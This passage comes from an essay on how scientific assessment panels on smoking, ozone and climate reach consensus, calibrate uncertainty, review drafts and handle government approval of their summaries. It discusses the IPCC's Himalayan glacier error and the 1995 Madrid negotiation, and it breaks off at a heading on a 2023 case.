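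The list of criteria helped people agree by breaking one large question into smaller ones. People who could not agree on whether smoking causes cancer could usually agree on how many studies had found an association and how strong it was. A member who still objected had to say which criterion the evidence failed.

Hamill, who told the wrapper story in a letter more than 40 years later, thought the criteria had revolutionised epidemiology. But according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006), researchers had already proposed such criteria during the smoking debates of the 1950s. Stallones's contribution, still a considerable one, seems to have been condensing an existing argument into a list that ten people could use.

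The list also came late, after the committee had been at work for seven months. In May, some of its members had heard the pathologist Oscar Auerbach describe precancerous changes in smokers' airways that he never found in non-smokers. LeMaistre and colleagues say his evidence persuaded most of those present to accept causation on the spot. The group at Saratoga Springs then tried out its criteria on smoking and lung cancer. The criteria therefore let members state openly, and in a common form, why the evidence had persuaded them, rather than serving as a neutral test set in advance.

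Some disagreements needed new calculations. The statistician Joseph Berkson had objected that smokers might differ from non-smokers in other ways that shortened their lives. Cochran asked Cuyler Hammond of the American Cancer Society, who was following more than a million men and women, to compare smokers with non-smokers who resembled them in height, education, religion, drinking habits, place of residence and exposure to hazards at work. Within 22 months, 1.64% of the smokers had died, compared with 0.88% of the non-smokers. The committee did no experiments, but it could ask the people who held the data to answer an objection, and Hammond's comparison strongly influenced the final meetings.

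### A separate verdict for each disease

The committee judged the evidence on smoking separately for each disease and varied its wording to match. The middle column of the table shows the death rate among male cigarette smokers divided by the rate among non-smokers, from seven studies that followed large groups of men over time.

| Disease | Ratio of death rates | The committee's verdict |
|---|---|---|
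| Lung cancer, men | 10.8 | Smoking is causally related, and its effect far outweighs all other factors |
| Lung cancer, women | No figure available | The data are less extensive but point in the same direction |
| Chronic bronchitis | 6.1, with emphysema | Smoking is the most important cause |
| Emphysema | 6.1, with bronchitis | There is a relationship, but not an established causal one |
| Cancer of the larynx, men | 5.4 | Smoking is a significant factor in causing it |
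| Cancer of the oesophagus | 3.4 | There is an association, but too little data to decide on cause |
| Cancer of the bladder, men | 1.9 | The data suggest an association but cannot settle its cause |
| Coronary artery disease, men | 1.7 | Smokers have a higher death rate, but it is not clear that smoking causes it |

*A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, a later summary by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calls smoking "a probable cause" of lung cancer in women. The committee did not use that often-repeated phrase. It had no analyses of women from the seven large studies, and it said only which way the smaller body of data on women pointed.

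Grading let a cautious member accept a firm verdict on lung cancer without accepting the same verdict on bladder cancer. But the members did not apply their criteria evenly. Parascandola and colleagues re-examined the evidence on four cancers and found that the committee discussed specificity and timing only for lung cancer. Even there, specificity was hard to show because smokers died more often of many diseases, so the committee had to argue that the excess was far greater for lung cancer. In practice, strength and coherence mattered most. When Parascandola and colleagues pooled the studies that compared patients with other people, the two cancers that the committee blamed on smoking had odds ratios (a measure of how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease) of 5.4 and 4.5. The other two had ratios of 2.4 and 2.3, though the committee never said that it had a threshold between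 the two pairs.

The Surgeon General's first report on smoking also used words inconsistently. It explained why "factor" was a weak word, then called smoking a "significant factor" in cancer of the larynx, so readers have had to work out that this counts as a finding of cause. The method lasted even so, and in the 2004 report on smoking the Surgeon General described the first report as the model for the 27 that followed.

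LeMaistre and colleagues acknowledge that the rule of unanimity kept out opinions that some members held strongly, and that many members thought the conclusions of their first strict review were too timid. Parascandola and colleagues also think the group process probably made the conclusions conservative. The effect was largest for heart disease. Coronary artery disease accounted for the largest share of the extra deaths among smokers in the seven studies, at 45%, compared with 16% for lung cancer. The committee would not call smoking a cause of coronary artery disease, but later Surgeon General's reports did.

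The members softened the omission in the summary of their findings, where they wrote that, for public health, it was "more prudent" to assume that the link with coronary disease was causal than to wait until no uncertainty remained. Readers therefore got both the formal verdict and separate advice on how to act while the question remained unresolved.

### Ozone: going back to the measurements

In 1985, scientists who studied the ozone layer received two alarming reports. One described a large and sudden loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. The other, based on satellite data, described a global decline since 1979 of about 1% a year in total ozone and about 3% a year at an altitude near 50 kilometres. Ground instruments had also recorded a worldwide decline, but a smaller one.

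At least one of these records had to be wrong, so no choice of words could reconcile them. In October 1986 NASA, two other US agencies, WMO and UNEP set up the Ozone Trends Panel under Robert Watson, with more than 100 scientists. Most assessments review the published literature, but this panel itself re-analysed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements of ozone. It estimated errors in the same way for all the records of how ozone varies with height, and ran model calculations to compare with the results.

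The main fault was in the diffuser plate, a reflecting surface that two satellite instruments shared. Each instrument measured the ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back into space and compared it with direct sunlight, which it viewed using the plate. The plate deteriorated in orbit. If it darkens faster than the analysts allow for, the sun seems dimmer than it is, the atmosphere seems to send back too large a share of the light, and the calculation shows a loss of ozone that has not happened. The panel found that the earlier analyses had relied on "unjustified and incorrect assumptions" about the rate of decay. Nobody could work out the true rate from the satellite data alone.

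The panel therefore compared satellite readings with ones that ground instruments had taken at nearly the same place and time, and adjusted the satellite record to match. The corrected record showed that ozone fell by about 2% to 3% between October 1978 and October 1985, whereas the original claim implied about 7%. The sun also grew less active over those years, which by itself should have reduced ozone by 0.7% to 2%.

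This ruled out the most alarming global figure, which came from the satellite analysts, but it did not show that CFCs were harmless. The ground stations' longer record showed that ozone over the middle and higher northern latitudes had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, even after the panel allowed for the solar cycle and other natural variation. In winter the fall was between 2.3% and 6.2%, more than the 0.8% to 2.0% that most models had predicted.

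The panel matched its wording to the strength of the evidence for each region. It said the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to the build-up of CFCs and other gases. For the tropics and most of the southern hemisphere, it said the ground network was not good enough to show a trend. For the Antarctic, where more than half the ozone overhead had vanished in spring, it concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible.

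Joint re-analysis can settle a dispute that a review of papers would leave open. *Global Trends in Total Ozone* (1988), published in *Science*, used data from one of the two satellite instruments and reported global losses about twice the estimated uncertainty. Reviewers who had only read such papers could have reported that published results conflicted, and perhaps guessed why. But joint re-analysis is expensive, and it works only when raw measurements exist and their owners will share them. It is also much better suited to questions about the past than to questions about the next hundred years.

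The regular ozone assessments went back to reviewing research, and their authors settled the final wording in person. For the 1994 edition, WMO and UNEP brought 80 participants to Les Diablerets, Switzerland, for four days in July, where they decided on the last changes to the chapters and wrote the executive summary together.

### Climate: fixed words for uncertainty

IPCC authors synthesise published work, much of it about a future that nobody can measure, so they usually cannot settle a disagreement by re-running the measurements. Under the IPCC's procedures, they should use calibrated language, fixed terms that stand for stated levels of probability or support.

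There are two scales. The confidence scale has five steps, from very low to very high. To place a finding on it, the authors judge how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome, and authors use it when they can put a number on that probability. Its main terms are these:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
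| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's 2013 report rated one of its sea level projections for both likelihood and confidence. If emissions stayed very high, average sea level would "likely" be 45 to 82 centimetres higher in the last two decades of this century than in the years around 1995, a finding given "medium confidence". "Likely" means that the IPCC saw at least two chances in three that the rise would fall within that range. There could be as much as one chance in three that it would fall outside the range, and the finding does not indicate whether the sea would then be higher or lower. "Medium confidence" means that the support for the estimate was moderate.

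With fixed terms, authors who would never all sign an unqualified prediction can look for a level of probability they all accept. They can argue about whether the evidence supports "likely" or "very likely", knowing how the two terms differ. The 1964 committee had no such scale, so its readers could not tell how much weaker a "significant factor" was than a "major cause".

The IPCC also asks its authors to report disagreement, which the 1964 committee chose not to do. Authors should identify differing views that have "significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. Lead authors must record any view that is scientifically valid but cannot be reconciled with the consensus, and if significant differences remain, an annex should describe them. But the authors who hold the majority view largely decide what counts as significant or valid. People who read only the summary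 may also miss a dissenting paragraph in a long chapter.

### What a consensus can leave out

The most serious objection to consensus statements is that a text everyone can accept may omit the most important dangers. The usual example is the treatment of sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report.

Seas rise because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. By 2007 researchers could model the expansion and the melting reasonably well, but not the sliding. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up in ways that the ice-sheet models did not reproduce. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century and stated that this left out future rapid changes in ice flow. It added that larger rises were possible, but that researchers knew too little to estimate their likelihood or give an upper limit.

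The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. Anyone comparing the headline figures would have thought the worst case had become milder, but the figures differed because the two reports treated the uncertainties differently.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Limits of Consensus* that emphasizing consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that the published numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. In their view, consensus was essential while governments still doubted the basic science, but once the science was generally credible, governments needed just as much to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus "may exclude or downplay". A climate scientist interviewed by IEEE Spectrum gave the example of the writer Bjørn Lomborg, who relied on the published range when telling American audiences that sea-level rise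 was no great problem. The warning about ice sheets was elsewhere in the report, and the range circulated without it.

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in *Science*, defended the IPCC and called several of these statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC authors to understate the risk. The IPCC authors did disclose what the range excluded, and inventing an upper limit would have been worse science. But leaving the unknown part out of the range meant that anyone who used the number treated that part as zero. People use assessments to make decisions, and an engineer planning a sea wall needs to know about the high end even if the experts can describe it only roughly.

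Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that scientists in general lean towards understatement. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist at NASA, described a "scientific reticence" about sea level and warned that people might regret it if it helped to "lock in future disasters". *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, reviewed comparisons of past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several effects of warming and had overestimated them less often. The paper called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism. Scientists lose more standing for raising a false alarm than for understating a risk.

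If that is the whole explanation, abolishing panels would change little, since the same people would be just as cautious in their own papers. A second explanation puts more of the blame on the group. Jessica O'Reilly, Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed participants and studied IPCC documents to find out why an earlier consensus on the West Antarctic ice sheet fell apart before the 2007 report. In their abstract, reproduced in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, they conclude that new findings had made the IPCC's authors less certain, but that the way the IPCC chose people and grouped them into writing teams also contributed. When every member of a panel must agree, the most doubtful member can in effect veto any sentence. The 1964 committee's experience fits this second explanation, since several members wanted stronger conclusions than the ones they signed.

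Both mechanisms are plausible, and their effects probably add together. The size of the bias is harder to judge, because Brysse and colleagues compared only a handful of climate variables and panels sometimes err in the other direction. Another volume of the same 2007 assessment said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. This was badly wrong, and the IPCC withdrew the statement in 2010.

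The Ozone Trends Panel was also right to replace an alarming number with a smaller one, because its members had found the fault in the instrument that produced the larger number. The sea-level authors had no evidence against a large contribution from the ice sheets, only no model that could simulate one. A panel has good grounds to drop an alarming estimate once it can show what is wrong with it, but leaving out a danger because nobody can calculate it is optimistic, even when the authors mean it as caution.

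### The IPCC's later changes

The IPCC changed both its advice to authors and its treatment of sea level. In its 2010 guidance on uncertainty, it asks authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would have large consequences. It also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion begins, which takes little effort but helps only if chapter teams do it.

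The 2013 range was higher than the 2007 range partly because it included an allowance for faster ice flow. According to the 2013 report, only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor could push the sea well above the range this century. The report expressed medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre.

For very high emissions, the 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 centimetres to about 1 metre by 2100. Its summary for policymakers added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and marked that figure as low confidence. The figure was based on a survey of experts' judgements and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, a process that many glaciologists doubt. The 2007 report had given no upper figure because the evidence was similarly uncertain.

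For sea level, this answers most of the objection. A planner can now find the expected range and a bad case in the same short document, with a label showing how far to trust each, much as the 1964 committee gave advice on heart disease before it could reach a verdict. The anchoring that Oppenheimer and colleagues described remains, because readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for "unlikely", when it means that the evidence was too poor to support a firm probability.

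The correction also took fourteen years. Between the two reports, researchers published the studies that gave the authors a figure to cite. The rules still require authors to work from the literature, so a danger that few people have studied will tend to get a sentence of warning but no figure, as rapid ice flow did in 2007.

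## Having the draft reviewed

A team of authors can all agree on a mistake, so most panels show their draft to experts who did not write it. The IPCC seeks comments from as many experts as it can find and from all its member governments. The ozone assessments use a smaller group of specialists, followed by a meeting. The 1964 committee showed its finished text to almost nobody, not even the agency that had asked for the report.

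### The IPCC's three rounds

The IPCC's authors send a first draft of each chapter to experts, who comment on its accuracy, completeness and balance. The IPCC's procedures allow them at least six weeks, and normally eight. The authors revise the chapter and send a second draft, along with a draft of the summary for policymakers, to the experts and to governments, who have at least eight weeks to comment. Each government combines the views of its ministries into one set of comments. After another revision, governments comment in writing on the summary alone, before the plenary session that approves it.

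Each chapter normally has two to four review editors. One is usually a member of the working group's bureau and another an independent expert, and none of them may have written or reviewed the chapter. They help find reviewers and attend the meetings where authors go through the comments. They must ensure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, and they report on this in writing. If serious disagreement remains, they can require an annex that sets it out. They can't rewrite the text themselves, because the lead authors keep responsibility for it.

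The drafts are confidential during the review. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. Under its earlier rules, the IPCC promised only to keep the comments in an open archive for at least five years.

Reviewers sent more than 90,000 comments on the IPCC's 2007 assessment, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC's procedures. The 2021 volume on the physical science alone drew about 78,000. Authors, who are volunteers with other jobs, must answer each comment in writing.

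### Ozone: answering reviewers in person

Review of the ozone assessments also starts with written comments, but the authors then meet reviewers in person to settle the last changes and the executive summary, as they did at Les Diablerets in 1994. In the 2018 edition by WMO and UNEP, the summary was 67 pages long and the whole assessment 588.

Objections are harder to brush off in a meeting. An author who promises to look at a paper may have to explain, in front of the person who recommended it, what difference it made. Meetings suit a field small enough for its leading specialists to gather in one place. The IPCC's rules encourage similar meetings with reviewers, but only if time and money permit, and tens of thousands of comments are too many to work through in a meeting. Outsiders also have less to check after a discussion than after a written exchange that anyone can download.

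### Smoking: consultants and burn bags

The 1964 committee got outside criticism while it was still working. It used about 150 consultants, many of them specialists in smoking and health whom Terry's rule had kept off the committee. They wrote special reports and reviewed evidence in their fields. But according to LeMaistre and colleagues, only the committee and the staff who put the report together knew its conclusions before publication.

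Most of the meetings took place in a temporary enclosure three floors below ground in the National Library of Medicine. In October 1963 *Newsweek* predicted that the report would be late because the Public Health Service, its parent department and the White House would all want to approve it. The members resolved that only they would approve the report. The following month a *Newsweek* reporter and photographer got into the meeting room with a photographer from the National Institutes of Health. Guthrie, the staff director, threw them out and fired the press officer who had arranged the visit.

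Staff took the text at night to government print shops outside the Public Health Service to produce proofs for the last meeting. A guard stood by, and the spoiled sheets went into burn bags. The Government Printing Office then printed the report under top-secret rules, and armoured trucks delivered it to the State Department on 10 January 1964. The Public Health Service received its copies late that day. At the press conference the next morning, a reporter asked whether the report was the service's official view. Terry said it was not, because his staff had not reviewed it yet. He accepted it on the service's behalf on 27 January.

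Because the draft was kept secret, no official could ask for a softer sentence, and tobacco companies could not prepare an answer to a leaked copy. But no outsider read the whole text looking for faults, and one might well have caught the committee's inconsistent use of the word "factor". The members partly made up for this by checking one another's work. At the October meeting, Bayne-Jones filled 19 pages with their changes in a day, and typists had a new draft ready by morning. A full IPCC assessment is too long for anyone to check as closely as the ten members checked their 387-page report.

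### How a false date survived two reviews

The best-known failure of IPCC review is in Working Group II's 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change. In the chapter on Asia, the authors wrote of Himalayan glaciers that "the likelihood of them disappearing by the year 2035" was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. "Very high" wasn't one of the IPCC's fixed terms for probability, though *The New York Times* misquoted it as one that was, "very likely". In the next sentence, the authors predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

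Readers didn't need to know anything about glaciers to see that they could not both vanish and cover 100,000 square kilometres. The starting figure was also wrong, since Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres. Cogley and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* that for the glaciers to disappear by 2035, they would have had to shrink 25 times faster after 1999 than in the previous four decades.

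The figures for area come from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, whose forecast was for 2350 and covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed his forecast with the date 2035, in an article about the Himalaya. The article also credited the claim about disappearance to a report by another glaciologist, Syed Iqbal Hasnain, which gives no such date. *New Scientist* ran a similar story that year, which the conservation group WWF cited in a 2005 report.

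The IPCC chapter cites the WWF report, and Cogley and colleagues took that report to be the source of the claim that the glaciers would disappear. Banerjee and Collins, in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (2010), an investigation for Yale Climate Connections, make a better case that the source was the magazine. The chapter matches the magazine's wording almost exactly, and its table of retreating glaciers contains the same arithmetic error. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but someone at the magazine had divided by 21, which gives 135. The WWF report has the correct rate.

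Banerjee and Collins suggest that an author pasted the magazine's text into the draft, perhaps as working notes, and that a colleague later added the WWF reference when a reviewer complained about missing sources. They call this speculation, but the arithmetic makes the copying itself hard to doubt.

Six experts reviewed the passage in the first draft, and none questioned the date. Experts made 12 comments on the section's second draft, and governments made four. Several of these comments should have been enough to stop the passage.

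| Reviewer | Comment on the second draft | Authors' reply | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, an ecologist | The glaciers cannot disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres | "Missed to clarify this one" | None |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some large glaciers in the western Himalaya may be growing, as papers she listed suggest | They could not get the papers and would consider them for the final version | None |
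| Government of Japan | Two questions about the probability of the melting | They had made "appropriate revisions" | They added "likely" to the sentence about area and left "very high" alone |
| Another reviewer | The table covers only Himalayan glaciers, so it cannot show that they are retreating fastest | "Revised the section" | None |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC staff | The section has only one reference | "More references added" | They added two, one of them the WWF report |

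Banerjee and Collins checked the replies against the published chapter. In eight cases the authors had said they had revised the text, but in five of those the text had not changed.

The Indian government objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The authors shortened that part of the summary, and the claim is not in the final version, as the Mail & Guardian reported, but it stayed in the chapter. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and a lead author of the volume on physical science, says he also warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006, before publication.

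The claim remained in print for nearly three years. Cogley and colleagues published their letter online on 20 January 2010. The same day, the IPCC (2010) stated that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The IPCC's leaders expressed regret. Banerjee and Collins noticed that, weeks later, people could still download the chapter without any warning of the error.

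### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August that the process was sound overall, and blamed the glacier error on people who had not followed the existing rules. The authors had not considered good comments carefully, and the review editors had not made them do so. Harold Shapiro, the economist who chaired the committee, told Scientific American that the number of comments might have overwhelmed them, though he said this was only his inference.

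The InterAcademy Council's figures for the Working Group II volume give his inference some support, because the Asia chapter received 671 comments on its second draft alone. The figures also show how unevenly reviewers spread their attention.

| Chapter | First draft, experts | Second draft, experts | Second draft, governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 931 | 627 | 90 |
| Asia | 882 | 526 | 145 |
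| Australia and New Zealand | 1,376 | 543 | 189 |
| Polar regions | 1,354 | 379 | 175 |
| Whole volume | 22,205 | 10,826 | 4,047 |

Asia has more than half of the world's people, but the chapter on Asia drew about a quarter fewer comments than the one on Australia and New Zealand. Reviewers volunteer, so they read what interests them. A draft can receive many comments even if no glaciologist has read its page on glaciers, so the committee recommended seeking out extra reviewers for subjects that lacked them.

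The committee's main proposal on review was to sort the comments by importance. Review editors would write a short summary of the most serious issues soon after each round closed. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other points of substance and ignore corrections of spelling and style. The committee also wanted clearer rules on sources outside peer-reviewed journals, including a label for them. It saw a weakness in the review's independence, because the co-chairs responsible for a report also choose the people who oversee its review. It suggested that a separate group or an outside scientific body could choose them, but was not sure that any existing body had both the standing and the capacity.

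The IPCC worked through the recommendations at four sessions between October 2010 and June 2012. Its biggest change was a procedure for correcting errors, which it adopted in May 2011. Anyone can now report a suspected mistake to the secretariat. If the chapter's authors agree, they draft a correction. If they don't, people who had no part in writing the chapter examine the claim, which can then go to an independent committee of at least three experts. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with what was known at the time.

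Under the IPCC's 2013 procedures, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs never are. The procedures dropped the older rules' requirement to label sources that have not been peer reviewed, which the InterAcademy Council had asked the IPCC to enforce. They raise the usual number of review editors per chapter from two to between two and four, but do not call for the summary of serious issues. The bureau still selects the review editors and normally supplies one of them.

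These changes would have made the glacier error less likely, but might not have prevented it. The rule on magazines would bar *Down to Earth*, but the chapter cited a WWF report instead, and authors may still use reports from such organisations if they check the quality.

### Whether wide review is worth the work

Critics searched the 938-page volume for mistakes, but a year after the scandal, Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* described the glacier claim as the only substantial error. That is a good record for a work of this size, though review was not the only reason for it, since most of the authors were careful to begin with.

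Publishing the comments probably built more trust than the review itself. Critics could see who had objected and what the authors had replied. The record embarrassed the authors, but it also showed that they had been careless rather than plotting to hide the objections. Readers of the 1964 report had no such record and had to rely on the reputation of ten men.

Review takes a lot of time. If authors spent only ten minutes on each of the 90,000 comments on the 2007 assessment, the replies took 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. The three review periods add up to at least 22 weeks, not counting the time spent on revisions. That is a small part of an assessment that takes five to seven years, but it would have been more than a third of the 1964 committee's 13 months.

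Opening the review to more people adds to the workload. Some governments had passed the second draft of recent assessments to any interested party in their country. People who answered the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire mostly liked the wider range of views, but some feared that campaigners would flood the authors with comments, and suggested requiring reviewers to supply evidence.

The glacier case suggests that a panel with limited time should spend less of it collecting comments and more checking the replies. Saltz and Fowler had found the problem by the second draft, but the chapter had no editor who would hold it back until the authors answered them.

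## Deciding whether governments must approve the text

In October 1963, the members of the 1964 committee resolved that nobody else would approve their report. They had already fought officials once for control of it. The leaders of the Public Health Service had personally assured them that they would run the study, but in May, six months after the first meeting, officials abruptly cut the time the members had to finish it. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the members insisted on complete control and threatened to resign together at a press conference and tell the public about the interference.

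The committee kept working until December, and its members approved every word of the text at the last meeting. Their threat to leave was hard to resist because Terry had spent months finding ten people whom neither the health charities nor the tobacco companies objected to, and few people would have trusted a second committee after the first had walked out in front of reporters. Nearly all the members also had full-time posts elsewhere, so they could easily have left.

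Officials still decided how to release the report, and they chose a Saturday, when the stock market was closed, because they feared its effects. Since nobody in the government had approved the findings, the government was not committed to them until Terry accepted the report sixteen days later. If he had refused, the members could have done little except complain.

### Ozone: the parties receive a finished report

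Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone panels report their conclusions to the parties through the treaty's secretariat. The article includes no step for the parties to approve the wording. The scientists agree on the executive summary among themselves, at meetings like the one at Les Diablerets, and government delegates receive the finished text.

Governments write the terms of reference before the assessment begins, and once they have the report they negotiate over the controls on chemicals. A delegation that dislikes a finding can argue in those negotiations that it does not justify an expensive measure, but cannot remove the finding from the report.

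This arrangement works partly because every country that joined the treaty promised to review the controls in light of such reports. A government can accept the panels' role in general without having to accept each sentence. When governments founded the IPCC in 1988, there was no climate treaty, so they had made no such promise.

### Climate: approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse IPCC reports in three ways, which the IPCC defines in a fact sheet. "Approval" applies to the summary for policymakers, the short document at the front of each report. Delegates discuss it line by line, and all participating governments must agree to each line. "Adoption" applies to the synthesis report, which draws together the volumes of a whole assessment. Delegates review it section by section, but approve its summary line by line. "Acceptance" applies to the long underlying report. Governments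 declare that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, without discussing it line by line.

The authors attend the approval session to make sure that every change to the summary is scientifically sound and consistent with the chapters. After governments have accepted a report, the authors may change the chapters only to correct small errors or to match the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing. Changing the chapters to match the summary can seem backwards, because the summary is supposed to follow from the evidence in the chapters.

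*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes how an approval session works. It usually takes a week, or two weeks online. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country and watch the text change on a screen, while the report's authors sit on a podium with members of the IPCC's bureau. When a delegate asks for a change, the authors say whether the chapters support it and suggest wording. If the argument drags on, the chair sends the countries involved to a "huddle" at the back of the room, or to a more formal contact group chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

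If the two sides cannot agree, the summary may report both views, for example in a footnote. Governments dislike being named there and usually ask to have their reservations recorded in the minutes instead. They may also agree among themselves to delete the passage.

Authors have no vote, but they have some power. The IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' consent, so delegates need the authors to accept their decisions. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", in his words, and they reached agreement the next day. The threat worked for the same reason it had worked for the smoking committee 51 years earlier. Governments wanted a document with scientists'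 names on it, and they could not write one themselves.

### Madrid, 1995

The best-known fight over a summary took place in Madrid in November 1995, when governments met to approve the physical science volume of the IPCC's second assessment. The scientists who wrote it wanted to state for the first time that people were probably already changing the climate. They had compared the observed pattern of warming with the patterns that climate models predict from greenhouse gases and pollution particles, and found that the two were growing more alike. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, pressed for more emphasis on the uncertainties.

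Delegates and authors argued at length over one adjective, rejecting "appreciable" and other words before settling on "discernible". The summary then read, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." "Discernible" was arguably the better word, because scientists could detect the influence but knew much less about how large it was.

Benjamin Santer, the American climate scientist who led the chapter on this question, then revised it in response to comments and to match the summary. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in *The Wall Street Journal* of corrupting its peer review. He pointed to doubts that appeared in the earlier draft but not in the published chapter. An industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, made the same charge. Santer and the IPCC's leaders answered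 that the rules required such revisions and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

They were right about the rules, but the rules made the charge easy to believe. A reader who learned that scientists had changed a chapter after a meeting of diplomats could reasonably suspect that the diplomats had dictated the changes, even though the delegates who pushed hardest in Madrid had wanted a weaker statement. Publishing a list of the changes, as the IPCC now requires, would have helped Santer a good deal.

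Approval also meant that governments with strong reasons to oppose the sentence had been present for the debate over it and let it stand, a benefit that Seitz's critics and defenders mostly overlooked.

### What governments change

People argued about approval mostly from anecdotes like this one until 2016, when Mach, Freeman and colleagues published *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They measured how all eight summaries from the IPCC's 2007 and 2013–14 assessments changed between the draft that governments received for written comment and the text that governments finally approved.

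Governments usually add more text than they delete when they edit the summaries. Every summary grew by 17% to 53%, not counting words in figures and tables. In the later assessment, the average length rose from about 8,300 words to about 10,500.

The summary of the 2014 volume on the impacts of climate change went through 886 changes. The authors made 598 of them before the plenary session, in response to governments' written comments, and delegates and authors made the other 288 during it. Mach and colleagues sorted the changes by purpose, giving each change up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Clarity and scientific rigour made up 38% of the purposes before the session and 23% during it. Making the text relevant to policy, adding examples, and adjusting emphasis and balance together rose from 26% to 47%.

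About a third of the changes were made in the session, but they accounted for 46% of the added length. Mach and colleagues think that authors respond more fully to governments face to face, when they have to satisfy everyone before moving on.

They also followed several passages that were politically sensitive, all from the 2013–14 assessment.

| Passage | Volume | Words in the draft | Words approved |
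|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming | Physical science | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions over time and the warming they cause | Physical science | 145 | 275 |
| Cost to the world economy | Impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Box on "dangerous" interference with the climate | Impacts | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation | Cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
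| Box on "dangerous" interference with the climate | Synthesis | 156 | 0 |

Most of these passages grew, some of them greatly. When governments care about a finding but can still agree on it, they tend to ask for more explanation. Material was cut where they could not agree. The volume on cutting emissions lost two-thirds of its passage on international cooperation and three figures that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income.

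De Pryck and Hulme explain that those figures were so contentious because governments were then negotiating the 2015 Paris Agreement, and several did not want the summary to contain material that was relevant to the talks. A chart that groups countries by income shows which group's emissions are growing fastest, and other countries can use it to demand larger cuts from that group. A similar conflict arose over a paragraph on how well the previous climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, had worked. Some of the authors complained afterwards that they had produced a summary *by* policymakers.

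The two boxes in the table suggest that the subject alone does not decide the outcome. Both dealt with the UN climate convention's aim of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate, but one grew by a third after long discussion and governments deleted the other. Mach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the mood of a session and how well the scientists chairing it manage it.

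Mach and colleagues found little support for another criticism, that governments made the summaries unreadable. After the governments' changes, four of the eight summaries were easier to read and four were harder, according to a standard score based on the length of words and sentences. The ideas in most of them were also connected more clearly. Jargon remained a problem, but it was already in the drafts.

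The study comes from insiders, who chose this summary because they knew it best. Christopher Field, one of the four authors, had co-chaired the working group whose 886 changes they classified. Their knowledge helped them see why each change was made, but a delegate who asks for more "balance" may want to weaken a finding, and people who spent days reaching agreement with that delegate may be inclined to accept the stated reason. Word counts have a different weakness, since a summary grows by the same amount whether governments add a useful example or a caveat that obscures the point.

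The comparison also starts from the draft sent to governments, so it misses anything authors had already left out because they expected governments to object. De Pryck and Hulme report that authors and bureau members look through governments' earlier comments for "red lines", which can lead them to censor themselves. The measured deletions are therefore probably a lower limit on what approval removes, though nobody has a good estimate of how often this self-censorship happens.

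### Whose emissions? A case from 2023

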